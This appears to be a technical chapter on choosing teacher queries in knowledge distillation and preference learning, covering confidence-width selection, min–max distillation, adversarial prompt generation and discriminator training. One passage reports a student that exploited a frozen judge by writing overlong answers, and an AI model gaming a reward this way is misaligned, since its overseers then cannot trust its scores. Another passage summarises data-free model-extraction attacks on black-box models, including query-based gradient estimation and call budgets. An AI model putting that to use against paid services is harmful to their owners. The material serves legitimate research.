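Suppose the bank has made 99 comparisons between answers that differed by one unit of detail and none between answers that differed in caution. With $\lambda = 1$, $V = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. Another prompt with $z = (1,0)$ has a width of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, and a prompt with $z = (0,1)$ has a width of 1. If $\beta = 1$ and the estimated gap is 0.5 for both, the true gap on the detail prompt lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a judge would prefer the teacher's answer 60% to 65% of the time. On the caution prompt, the gap could be between −0.5 and 1.5, which puts the judge's preference for the teacher between 38% and 82%, so the bank can't tell which answer is better.

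A query on the caution prompt turns $V$ into $\mathrm{diag}(100, 2)$ and lowers that prompt's width to $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. A query on the detail prompt achieves almost nothing:

| Feature difference | Width now | After querying (0, 1) | After querying (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0995 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The last row is a prompt on which the answers differ in both respects. Its width falls from 0.80 to 0.57 although nobody has queried it, because it shares a direction with the caution prompt. Nothing in the table depends on which answer the judge preferred, so a trainer who knows the feature differences can calculate how a query will change every width before making the query.

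### Two ways to spend the budget

With a fixed pool of prompts, the trainer can compute the width of every prompt, query the teacher on the one with the largest width, update $V$ and repeat. If prompts arrive one at a time, as in a live service, the trainer can query the teacher only when a prompt's width exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$.

Under the threshold rule, the number of paid queries has a ceiling that doesn't depend on how many prompts arrive. The reason is that each query enlarges the determinant of $V$ by a known factor:

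$$\det(V + zz^\top) = (1+w^2)\det V.$$

The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to $\beta^d/\sqrt{\det V}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so for a fixed $\beta$ each wide prompt removes a fixed share of the plausible weights. After $n$ paid queries, $\det V$ is at least $\lambda^d(1+\Gamma^2)^n$. But if no feature difference is longer than 1, $n$ queries add at most $n$ to the sum of the diagonal of $V$, which keeps the determinant below $(\lambda + n/d)^d$. Putting the two together gives

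$$n\log(1+\Gamma^2) \le d\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

The left side grows in proportion to $n$, but the right side grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so $n$ is bounded. With two features, $\lambda = 1$ and $\Gamma = 0.5$, the trainer sends the teacher at most 22 prompts, even from a pool of a million. If every prompt lies along one of the two axes, the actual number is six, three for each axis.

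The same argument applies to the widest-first rule. The sum of the queried prompts' squared widths grows only logarithmically with the number of queries $T$, so their average width falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Each query goes to the widest prompt in the pool at that time, so the average width of every other prompt falls at least as fast.

The ceiling on paid queries rises in proportion to the number of features, though. The last layer of LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 4,096 features, which puts the ceiling at about 46,000 queries with the same threshold. That would save a trainer with 50,000 prompts very little. The guarantee is useful only if the pool of prompts is far larger, or if the feature differences that occur in practice fill only a small part of the space.

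### Savings when both answers are on the table

Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. In their example, all but one of $N$ prompts have the feature difference $z = (1,0)$, and the odd one has $z = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which give every prompt the same reward gap, $\alpha/2$. A trainer who samples a few prompts at random will almost certainly miss the odd one. Among weights no longer than the true ones, those that best fit the sample are $(\alpha, 0)$. These give the odd prompt a gap of $-\alpha/2$, so the trained model picks the worse answer there. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random queries, the probability of this is at least 98%, and the model then loses 9.2 units of reward on the odd prompt.

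The widest-first rule picks the odd prompt by the second query at the latest, because all widths are equal at the start and the odd prompt is the widest once the trainer has queried an ordinary one. Das and colleagues prove that the loss under this rule has an upper bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Both results measure the loss on the single worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts in the example, random choice loses only about 0.001 per prompt, which most trainers would accept unless the odd prompt were something dangerous. The upper bound also contains a factor $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ that plausible weights allow. In the example, $\kappa$ is about $N^2$, so the bound is far larger than the actual loss unless the budget is very large. With a budget of 100, the general theorem is too loose to show that active choice does better in the example,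 so we have to work through the rule by hand to see it.

In experiments, the rule did well on small models. Das and colleagues had GPT-2, a small early language model, complete film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier that preferred positive reviews as the judge. A reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen by width, predicted the classifier's preferences better than one trained on 40% chosen at random. They also trained Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, on general dialogue. With 2,000 comparisons each, the model trained on actively chosen comparisons beat the one trained on randomly chosen comparisons 60% of the time. For that test, they deliberately built a pool in which 4,500 of 8,000 pairs had nearly equal rewards, which they expected to hurt random choice. The advantage could be smaller with an ordinary pool.

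Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, analyse the threshold rule. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest nonzero reward gap between the best answer to a prompt and any other answer. If the uncertainty about a pair, $\beta$ times its width, is below $\Delta$, the trainer can't confuse the best answer with a worse one and doesn't need the label. Since $\beta$ grows as $\sqrt d$, the width threshold $\Gamma$ has to be about $\Delta/\sqrt d$. The number of prompts whose width exceeds $\Gamma$ is at most on the order of $d/\Gamma^2$, ignoring logarithms, so the number of paid queries is on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$, however long the service runs. But with 4,096 features and a gap of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is almost 7 billion. The trainer must also know $\Delta$ in advance or search for a threshold that works.

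Unlike the theory, the practical method does not use an ellipsoid. It trains a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and treats the model itself as the reward. It requests a label when the model's estimated reward gap is small, and otherwise trains on the label the model predicts (a pseudo-label). This gap is similar to the margin between the student's top two labels, so the results are evidence for a margin rule more than for confidence sets.

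Ji and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, and both scored higher than ordinary DPO on three tests of reasoning and truthfulness while using far fewer labels. The first averaged 65.88 with 16,000 labels, against 62.80 for ordinary DPO with 62,000. The second averaged 67.24 with 3,652 labels, against 64.67 with 6,751. On two tests of chat quality judged by GPT-4 models, the first model scored slightly below ordinary DPO (7.20 against 7.41 on one of them), while the second scored above it.

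Much of the improvement came from the pseudo-labels, about 76% of which were correct by the end of training. When Ji and colleagues left them out and skipped the confident pairs, the first model needed 34,000 labels and scored 62.90, almost the same as ordinary DPO. Selection alone therefore halved the number of labels without raising the score. Distillation has no counterpart to a pseudo-label that is as easy to produce, because a model can guess which of two answers is better far more easily than it can guess what a stronger model would write.

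### Standing in for the answer nobody has bought

In these studies, the trainer already has both answers and asks only which is better. A distiller has to request the answer from the teacher, so it can't compute the feature difference $z$ or its confidence width before the call.

Allowing for every answer the teacher might give doesn't help pick a prompt. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the teacher's unseen answer could always lie in the least explored direction. With $V = \mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, the largest possible width is then between 1 and 2 for every prompt, and it varies only with what the student wrote. The known feature differences in the table gave widths from 0.1 to 1.

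A better option is to predict the teacher's features from answers already bought. Suppose a small model trained on past calls predicts a feature difference of $m$, with a covariance matrix $C$ for its errors. The expected squared width is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top V^{-1} z\big] = m^\top V^{-1} m + \mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}C).$$

If the prediction is $m = (1,0)$ and certain, the width is 0.1 as before. If the teacher's level of caution is uncertain, with a variance of 0.25, the expected squared width rises from 0.01 to 0.26, or a width of about 0.51. Uncertainty about what the teacher will write is therefore a reason to query it, if that uncertainty lies in a direction with little evidence. But the predictor learns from past calls, so its prediction and its estimate of its own error are least reliable on kinds of prompts the trainer has never sent to the teacher.

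Features from a free model could also replace the teacher's, as long as the free model differs from the student in the same directions as the paid teacher does. Alternatively, the trainer could sample several answers to each prompt from the student and score the prompt by the greatest width between any two of them. This needs no second model but, like other scores from one student, it misses errors the student makes confidently.

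Nor is width quite what a distiller wants. It measures how uncertain the reward gap is, and a gap can be large and certain at the same time. Take $V = \mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and $\beta = 1$ again, with estimated weights of $(2, 0.5)$. On the detail prompt, the teacher's answer is better by 1.9 to 2.1. On the caution prompt, the gap lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The widest-first rule buys the caution prompt, although the student has more to learn from the teacher's answer to the other one. The largest gap that any plausible weights allow,

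$$\max_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}} \theta^\top z = \hat\theta^\top z + \beta\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z},$$

takes both into account. It is 2.1 for the detail prompt and 1.5 for the caution prompt.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Jia (2025), in *Online Knowledge Distillation with Reward Guidance*, builds a full distillation method on this worst case. Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the average reward $r$ of the answers that a model $\pi$ writes to prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, and let $\pi_E$ be the teacher. The student $\hat\pi$ solves

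$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}(D)}\; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r).$$

Here $D$ is a set of comparisons, and $\mathcal{R}(D)$ contains every reward function whose log-likelihood on $D$ is within $\zeta$ of the best. The inner step searches for the reward in $\mathcal{R}(D)$ under which the student falls furthest behind the teacher, and the outer step trains the student to reduce that shortfall. With no comparisons, any difference from the teacher might matter. As comparisons accumulate, rewards that value irrelevant differences drop out of the set, and the student can stop imitating those differences. Jia wants this because a small student can't copy everything and the teacher's answers are sometimes poor.

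For a linear reward and an ellipsoidal confidence set, the inner maximum is the expression above for the largest plausible gap, with $z$ replaced by its average over all prompts. If the student is too cautious on half the prompts and not cautious enough on the other half, the differences can cancel in this average, and the objective then shows no shortfall unless the features also distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The objective is used to update the student and doesn't rank prompts, so they have to be chosen separately.

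The offline algorithm works from a fixed set of comparisons. Searching over a confidence set directly is awkward, so Jia drops the constraint and adds the log-likelihood to the objective with a weight. The reward model then has to explain the comparisons and expose the student's weaknesses at once. For $N$ comparisons and a linear reward, the student's shortfall against $\pi^*$, the best student of its kind, is with probability $1-\delta$ at most on the order of

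$$(1+e^{2B})\,\big\|\phi(\pi_E)-\phi(\pi^*)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\sqrt{\frac{d\log(BN)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The norm in the middle is a width that measures the average feature difference between the teacher and the best student, using a matrix $\Sigma$ that averages $zz^\top$ over the comparisons. It is small if the comparisons cover the directions in which the two models differ. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons. $B$ is the greatest allowed length of the weight vector, and the factor $1+e^{2B}$ is about 400 at $B = 3$ and 22,000 at $B = 5$. The bound also compares the student only with others of its size, so a student that meets it could still be far behind the teacher.

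In the online algorithm, the set of comparisons starts empty. In each round the trainer draws a prompt at random, collects an answer from the teacher and one from the current student, records the teacher's answer as the better one, and solves the min–max problem again with the enlarged set. Let $\pi^t$ be the student after round $t$ and $r^*$ the true reward. Jia bounds the total shortfall over $T$ rounds:

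$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*, r^*) - J(\pi^t, r^*)\big] \le O\Bigg((1+e^{2B})\sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{TB}{d\lambda_1}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(d\log(Bt)+\log(1/\delta)\big)}\Bigg),$$

where $\lambda_1$ is a positive constant. Apart from logarithms, the total grows as $d\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round falls as $d/\sqrt T$. With 4,096 features and 5,000 rounds, $d/\sqrt T$ is still about 58 before the exponential factor, whereas under the same assumptions no shortfall can exceed $2B$.

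The proof also has a gap, so the online bound doesn't cover the algorithm as written. The proof first uses the fact that $\pi^t$ solves the min–max problem. To bound the sum of the widths, it then takes $\pi^t$ to be the student whose features differ most from the teacher's in poorly explored directions. The published algorithm doesn't choose the student that way, and in general no single student satisfies both conditions. As a compromise, the practical version adds a small training step that pushes the student towards such feature differences to encourage exploration.

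For the experiment, Jia used GPT-4 as the teacher and LLaMA2-7B as the student, with 100,000 prompts from public collections that already contained GPT-4's answers. The reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, which matches the theory's assumption of a linear reward on fixed features. For the offline comparisons, several open models answered prompts and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. The online version began with a reward model trained on those ratings and then added 1,000 prompts in each of five rounds. The scores are averages over five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics:

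| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation on GPT-4's answers | 49.7 |
| Best of ten GPT-4 answers per prompt | 50.6 |
| Offline min–max | 53.6 |
| Online, 1 round | 54.8 |
| Online, 3 rounds | 56.8 |
| Online, 5 rounds | 57.6 |
| GPT-4 itself | 83.2 |

An improvement of 7.9 points over plain distillation is large, and other students improved too. A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 48.9 with plain distillation to 55.4 after five online rounds, and one with 7 billion went from 63.6 to 67.0. The larger model had scored 63.7 before any distillation, so plain training on GPT-4's answers had not raised its score.

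Jia also tested a more conventional pipeline that first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the student on that reward and the teacher's answers. It reached 49.9 with offline comparisons and 51.9 with online ones, compared with 53.6 and 57.6 for the min–max version. This is the best evidence that guarding against a range of plausible rewards helps, but the min–max version also differs by updating the reward model while the student trains.

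None of this measures how many teacher calls query selection saves. Jia picked each round's 1,000 prompts at random from a pool that already had teacher answers. The offline comparisons also used at least two GPT-4 calls per pair for ratings, which plain distillation didn't need, so the scores don't compare methods at an equal number of queries. To measure the value of selection, someone would have to run the online version twice with the same number of calls, once with random prompts and once with prompts chosen by predicted width or largest plausible gap.

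### A teacher that never loses

Recording every teacher answer as the winner removes the need for a judge, but it doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model that the theory relies on. Jia assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1 and weight vectors have length at most $B$, so no reward gap can exceed $2B$, and the teacher's chance of winning a comparison is at most $\sigma(2B)$. This limit is 88% for $B=1$, 98.2% for $B=2$ and 99.75% for $B=3$, and is always below 100%. Even if the teacher had the greatest possible advantage on every prompt, the chance that it would win 1,000 comparisons in a row, as the online algorithm records in every round, is about one in 76 million for $B=2$.

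One could raise $B$ until long winning streaks become likely. With $B = 5$, the teacher could win 1,000 in a row about 96% of the time, but only if it had the maximum advantage on every prompt. The factor $1+e^{2B}$ in both bounds would also rise to about 22,000.

The mismatch matters most where the student is already good. If the two answers to a prompt are equally good, a real judge would prefer the student's half the time, and the reward model would learn that the difference between them doesn't matter. With a fixed label that always favours the teacher, it learns to reward whatever distinguishes the teacher's answer, including its verbal habits and errors. The reward model then works much like a discriminator between teacher and student text. This pushes the student to imitate the teacher, although part of Jia's purpose was to avoid copying the teacher's weak answers. Starting from a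 reward model trained on real ratings should soften the effect, and the scores did keep rising for five rounds. As the student improves, a larger share of the fixed labels will be wrong. A trainer could have a judge check a small random sample of pairs in each round and stop using fixed labels once the student wins a noticeable share.

### Linear rewards, fixed features and repeated prompts

The ellipsoid depends on two assumptions that language models don't obviously satisfy: that the reward is linear, and that the features stay the same while the student learns. Das and colleagues extend their theory to relax the first. They replace the ellipsoid with a set of functions that predict the judgements well enough, and the width of a pair becomes the largest difference between any two of these functions' predictions for it. The loss still shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, with a more general measure of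 complexity in place of the number of features. However, nobody can search such a set exactly for a neural network.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, take a more practical route. A small change in a network's parameters changes its output by approximately the gradient times that change, so close to its current state even a complicated network is roughly linear. They use DPO, in which the language model itself is the reward, and put the gradient of that reward where $\phi$ stood:

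$$w = \big\|\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and the double bars with the subscript $V^{-1}$ denote the same square root as before. As the model learns, its gradients change, and so do the features. Their error bound holds for very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that it extends to the transformer architecture of language models.

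A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of add-on weights and compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the geometry. Using fewer numbers gave worse results, and using more didn't improve them. They also scale every gradient to length 1 because long texts produce smaller gradients, which would make the rule favour short answers.

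In each round, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts, had the current model write three answers to each, and chose 50 of the 3,000 resulting pairs for a reward model trained on human judgements to label. Across three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, summarising posts and answering questions at length, their method generally led to higher rewards than random choice or the method of Das and colleagues. Part of the advantage over the Das method may come from fresher answers, because the Das method, run in its original form, doesn't write new ones as the model improves. The researchers also expect selection methods to perform more alike on noisy data and with larger models. With the 7-billion-parameter model on summaries, their method had no clear advantage by the last round. The method is appealing for distillation because both answers in each pair come from the student, so computing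 the width takes no teacher calls. But it still has the weakness of comparing the student only with itself.

Near-duplicates can fill a batch here just as they can with BALD, even if the reward is linear. If the pool contains ten rewordings of the caution prompt, a trainer who picks the ten prompts with the greatest width requests labels for all of them, although by the tenth the width would have fallen to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. The practical method of Das and colleagues has this flaw because it updates $V$ only after each batch. Lin and colleagues update $V$ after every selection within the batch, which they can do without waiting for labels because $V$ doesn't depend on the labels.

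Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attack the same problem without an ellipsoid. They report that an earlier attempt to choose comparisons by BALD did no better than random choice, and they blame redundant batches and poor uncertainty estimates. Their method, BAL-PM, scores a prompt $x$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ as

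$$\text{score} = U(x,y_1,y_2) + c\,H(X \cup \{x\}).$$

$U$ is the BALD score from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. $H$ estimates the entropy of the set $X$ of prompts chosen so far, with $x$ added. It is high when the prompts are spread widely through feature space. The constant $c$ balances $U$ and $H$.

The method estimates $H$ from the distances between neighbouring prompts. A prompt in a sparse region of the pool scores high, and each prompt already chosen nearby lowers its score. The distances never change, so after each selection the method only updates a count of chosen neighbours, which lets it build a varied batch quickly. Including the unchosen pool in the calculation matters early on, when an estimate based only on the few chosen prompts can make a crowded region look empty and lead the method to select near-duplicates from it.

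Melo and colleagues needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to learn human preferences equally well on summaries of Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. Their entropy term needs only the prompts, so a distiller can compute it for the whole pool before the first teacher call, whereas $U$ requires two answers to compare.

Prompts chosen for one student may also not suit another. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same 2-billion-parameter model on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three sets of comparisons. One version had its highest win rate after training on the set that gave the other its lowest. A company that distils several students from one teacher may therefore need to select prompts separately for each, which reduces the saving.

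## Can prompts be written to provoke disagreement?

The methods so far rank existing prompts, so they miss any disagreement that no prompt in the pool reveals. The trainer could instead write new prompts meant to make the student and teacher answer differently.

Researchers call writing prompts to provoke disagreement "adversarial distillation", but *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows that they also use the term for a different method. The first method trains a generator to write inputs that widen the gap between teacher and student, which changes which queries the trainer sends to the teacher. The other trains a judge to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, which changes what the student learns from answers the trainer already has.

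### A generator that widens the gap

The generator approach comes from image classification, where companies often release a trained model without the images they trained it on. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023), a survey, credits Micaelli with the first version. Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, trained a generator $G$ that turns random noise $z$ into an image. Let $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ be the teacher's and student's scores for the $n$ possible classes of image $x$. The objective is

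$$\min_S \max_G\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\,\big\|T(G(z)) - S(G(z))\big\|_1\Big],$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. In each round, the trainer adjusts the student five times to shrink the gap on generated images, then adjusts the generator once to widen it. Once the student has learned one kind of image, the gap there closes and the generator has to produce another kind. This also keeps the images varied, since a generator that repeated itself would soon produce no gap at all. Jia's min–max objective has the same shape, but its inner maximum runs over plausible rewards and leaves the prompts alone.

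On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the student reached 93.3% accuracy without seeing a real photograph. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for the original images reached 93.9%. Training on unrelated street scenes gave 44.5%, and training on random noise gave 10.1%, about what guessing would give. With 100 classes, the gap between students trained on generated and original images was wider, at 67.7% against 73.3%.

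### What the search costs in calls

Fang and colleagues had the teacher's weights, so they could run it as often as they liked. Their CIFAR-10 settings imply 25,000 rounds of six steps with 256 images each, or 38.4 million teacher evaluations. That is 768 for every image in the original training set. They also used the weights to calculate how each pixel affected the teacher's output, information that a paid teacher doesn't provide.

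Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, played the same game against a teacher that returns only class probabilities. To learn how to change an image $x$, they also send a slightly altered copy $x + \epsilon u$, where $u$ is a random direction, and calculate

$$\frac{L(x+\epsilon u) - L(x)}{\epsilon},$$

where $L$ is the gap between the two models. If the result is positive, they move the generator's output towards $u$, and otherwise away from it. Trying $m$ directions makes the estimate more accurate but takes $m+1$ calls per image. With five student batches for each generator batch, the share of calls that trains the student is $5/(5+m+1)$, which is 71% for one direction and 31% for ten. The crude estimate turned out to be the better buy. The student reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 million calls with one direction and after 20 million with ten.

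With 2 million calls, the student reached 95.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with the teacher's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, it took 20 million calls to reach 88.1%, compared with the teacher's 95.5%. Neither call count includes the calls spent tuning the method. At the invented rates used earlier, one cent per answer and 10,000 calls a day, 20 million calls would cost 200,000 dollars and take five and a half years.

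A suitable pool of existing images worked better than generated inputs. When Truong and colleagues sent the CIFAR-10 teacher photographs from CIFAR-100, which come from the same larger collection, the student reached 93.5% accuracy. Images of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. Generating inputs from scratch therefore makes most sense when no related pool exists, but people training language models can usually find plenty of public prompts.

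Later methods need fewer calls. The student in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million calls. But *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, found that data-free attacks needed on average more than 100 calls for each example in the target model's training set, and it casts doubt on whether they threaten models for complex tasks. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports the first data-free attacks limited to fewer than 40,000 calls.

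An untrained generator wastes some teacher calls at the start because its first images are pure noise, as *DiMEx* (2026) points out. *DiMEx* instead starts with a diffusion model, an image generator already trained on pictures. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also uses one, with a limit of only 5,000 teacher calls for CIFAR-10. It sends each synthetic image to the teacher once and never adjusts an image in response to the teacher's answer. Its call count is low because it starts with a good generator and skips the search for disagreement, which takes many calls.

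### When the widest gap is on nonsense

Fang and colleagues' generator produced images that people can't recognise, but the student learned well from them. The researchers warn that if the student learns too slowly, the generator drifts towards "abnormal" images on which the student's and teacher's outputs are very different, and training becomes unstable. For tasks that label every pixel, they recommend maximising $\log(1+\text{gap})$ instead of the gap between the two outputs. This halves the generator's gradient when the gap is 1 and cuts it to a tenth when the gap is 9.

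That steadies the training but doesn't change the objective. Fang and colleagues justify training on hard inputs by noting that the gap between student and teacher on those inputs is an upper bound on the average gap over all possible inputs. But nearly all possible prompts are gibberish that no user sends. No budget is large enough to close the gap on every possible prompt, which would also close it on real ones. Short of that, the trainer pays for the teacher's replies to gibberish, and a small student uses some of its limited capacity to imitate them.

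Experiments with text only partly support this. *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020) trained a generator to write examples for a task of classifying how two sentences relate in meaning. Without safeguards, the generator repeated a few common tokens, and the adversarial step made the student worse, leaving it at 56.3% accuracy. Pre-training the generator and adding a second loss raised the student's accuracy to 65.1%, with text that was more varied but still nonsense. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also notes that random queries can be enough to copy services built on BERT, an early language model. These are classifiers with only a few labels. A student that has to write legal summaries would probably learn much less from the teacher's replies to nonsense.

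One remedy is to restrict the generator. *Teacher Guided Training* (2022) warns that a generator trained to find hard text can drift away from the real task, so it keeps a pre-trained generator fixed and looks for hard examples by making small changes to the generator's internal representation of real ones. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) asks its image generator for realism and a wide gap at once. For prompts, a simple version of that idea would be to maximise

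$$\text{gap}(x) + \lambda \log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the prompt. Suppose it gives each token of a gibberish prompt a probability of 1 in 50,000 and each token of a normal question 1 in 10. For 20 tokens, the logarithms are about −216 and −46. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the gibberish would need a gap 3.4 units wider to be chosen. The trainer still has to pick $\lambda$, and too high a value rules out the rare prompts that were the reason for writing new ones.

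### Asking the teacher to write the hard prompts

A strong language model can write natural prompts without any of this machinery. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, used ChatGPT in three roles: as the teacher, as a referee that finds the student's weak spots, and as a generator of new prompts. They had little choice, since estimating slopes from small changes to an input works for images and class probabilities but not for written answers. Their students were LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and they started from 52,000 existing instructions. Each round has three stages:

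1. **Imitate.** The trainer fine-tunes the student on ChatGPT's answers.
2. **Find hard prompts.** ChatGPT scores the teacher's and the student's answers to every instruction collected so far. It does this twice, with the answers in opposite order, because such referees tend to favour one position. An instruction counts as hard if the teacher's average score is at least one point higher.
3. **Generate new ones.** ChatGPT writes 3,000 instructions that resemble randomly chosen hard ones in subject and type of task, and 3,000 in the same subjects as easy ones but more unusual. The trainer discards any that overlap too much with existing instructions.

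Three rounds added 18,000 instructions, for a total of 70,000. On 80 open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, the 13-billion-parameter student, Lion-13B, scored 98.4% as high as ChatGPT. Vicuna-13B, another LLaMA student trained on a similar amount of data, scored 92.6% as high. Lion-13B was much further behind ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it got 36.2% right, compared with 48.9% for ChatGPT and 23.3% for Vicuna-13B.

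Vicuna's training data differed in many ways, so the tests in which Jiang and colleagues varied their own recipe are better evidence about hard prompts. With the 7-billion-parameter student and the same number of new instructions each time, they got:

| New instructions | Open-ended questions (% of ChatGPT's score) | BIG-Bench Hard (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All modelled on hard ones | 89.6 | 30.8 |
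| Two hard to one easy | 93.0 | 33.1 |
| Half and half | 93.8 | 32.0 |
| All modelled on easy ones | 90.0 | 24.3 |

Hard prompts clearly help with reasoning, although ChatGPT also had different instructions for writing hard and easy prompts. But using only hard prompts gave worse results than a mixture on both tests. Raising the threshold for "hard" from one point to two also lowered the scores slightly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to less variety among the hard prompts.

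The 70,000 training examples understate the number of teacher calls. Jiang and colleagues report about 450,000 calls, at a cost of nearly 900 dollars, and their settings account for most of them:

| Role | Calls |
|---|---|
| Teacher: one answer to each of 70,000 instructions | 70,000 |
| Referee: two verdicts on 52,000, then 58,000, then 64,000 pairs | 348,000 |
| Generator: 18,000 new instructions | 18,000 |
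| Total | 436,000 |

Discarded instructions may explain the rest. More than three quarters of the calls went to the referee, and each training example took about 6.4 calls. With the same number of calls, a trainer could have collected plain answers to 450,000 prompts, but this experiment doesn't show which approach would have produced the better student. The closest comparison is with WizardLM-7B, whose training took 624,000 calls. It scored 88.0% on the open-ended questions, against 93.8% for Lion-7B, but its prompts were also different.

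Many of the referee calls look avoidable. The generator needs at most 3,000 hard instructions per round as examples. If one in five instructions is hard, checking a random 15,000 would find about 3,000. At two calls each, three rounds would take 90,000 referee calls instead of 348,000. A free local model could also act as referee, if its judgments were good enough.

Lion never measures the gap on a new prompt before requesting the teacher's answer. It assumes that a prompt similar to a hard one will also be hard, so it belongs with the methods that predict disagreement from the gap on earlier calls. This keeps the prompts natural, but if no earlier instruction tested a weakness, Lion can find it only by luck, most likely through the unusual prompts modelled on easy ones. Because ChatGPT compares its own answers with the student's, some "hard" prompts may be ones where the student merely wrote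 in a different style.

### Training a judge on the answers

The other kind of adversarial method is the discriminator training of Ye and colleagues, which they named generative adversarial distillation (GAD) in November 2025. The discriminator is the judge, and the generator is the student itself, which generates answers and never prompts. If $y_T$ is the stored teacher answer to prompt $x$, $y_S$ a new answer from the student $\pi$, and $s$ the judge's score, the objective is

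$$\min_s \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_T) - s(x,y_S)\big)\big].$$

The student is trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to narrow the score difference that the judge's training widens. The student writes eight answers to each prompt. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more probable.

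The judge has to keep learning while the student trains. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The judge also needs a warm-up phase before adversarial training begins. On held-out chat prompts, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with GAD and 49.2 with plain fine-tuning, but GAD without the warm-up scored 49.0, no better than plain fine-tuning.

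These scores come from GPT-4o, which compares each answer with one of its own, and 50 means equal quality. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, slightly above the 51.7 of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But the same student had scored 50.0 before distillation, so this scale hardly separates the two models. The distilled student's answers were also a third longer than the teacher's, which may have raised its score. Human evaluators did prefer GAD to plain fine-tuning and to the undistilled students, giving it more than half of the verdicts in almost every comparison.

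### Two repairs to the judge

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work on the fact that the judge trains only against the latest student. Suppose the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The judge then sees only refusals, and may no longer penalise invented facts when they return. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal judge's score is

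$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability of writing the answer, $q$ is the probability of the answer among the student answers used to train the judge, and $c(x)$ is any constant for that prompt. In their example, the teacher gives a good answer 80% of the time and the current student 20%. The ideal judge then scores the good answer 2.77 above the bad one. If recent students gave the good answer half the time, and half of the judge's training examples come from them, the difference falls to 2.01. The order stays the same, but the reward reacts less to one momentary version of the student.

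Ma and colleagues' method keeps the 4,096 most recent comparisons, which cover about 16 training steps, and draws half of each judge batch from them. The student still learns only from new answers. With two students and three grading models, average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than with GAD, with gains in all 24 combinations of student, grader and test set. As they note, these aren't independent tests, because they share prompts and reference answers.

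Another flaw is that the judge's loss only rewards separating the student's eight answers from the teacher's, while GRPO needs differences in score among the eight. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all eight scores are identical. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers each score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If the judge instead gives the better student answer 1 and the other −1, the average loss rises to 0.181.

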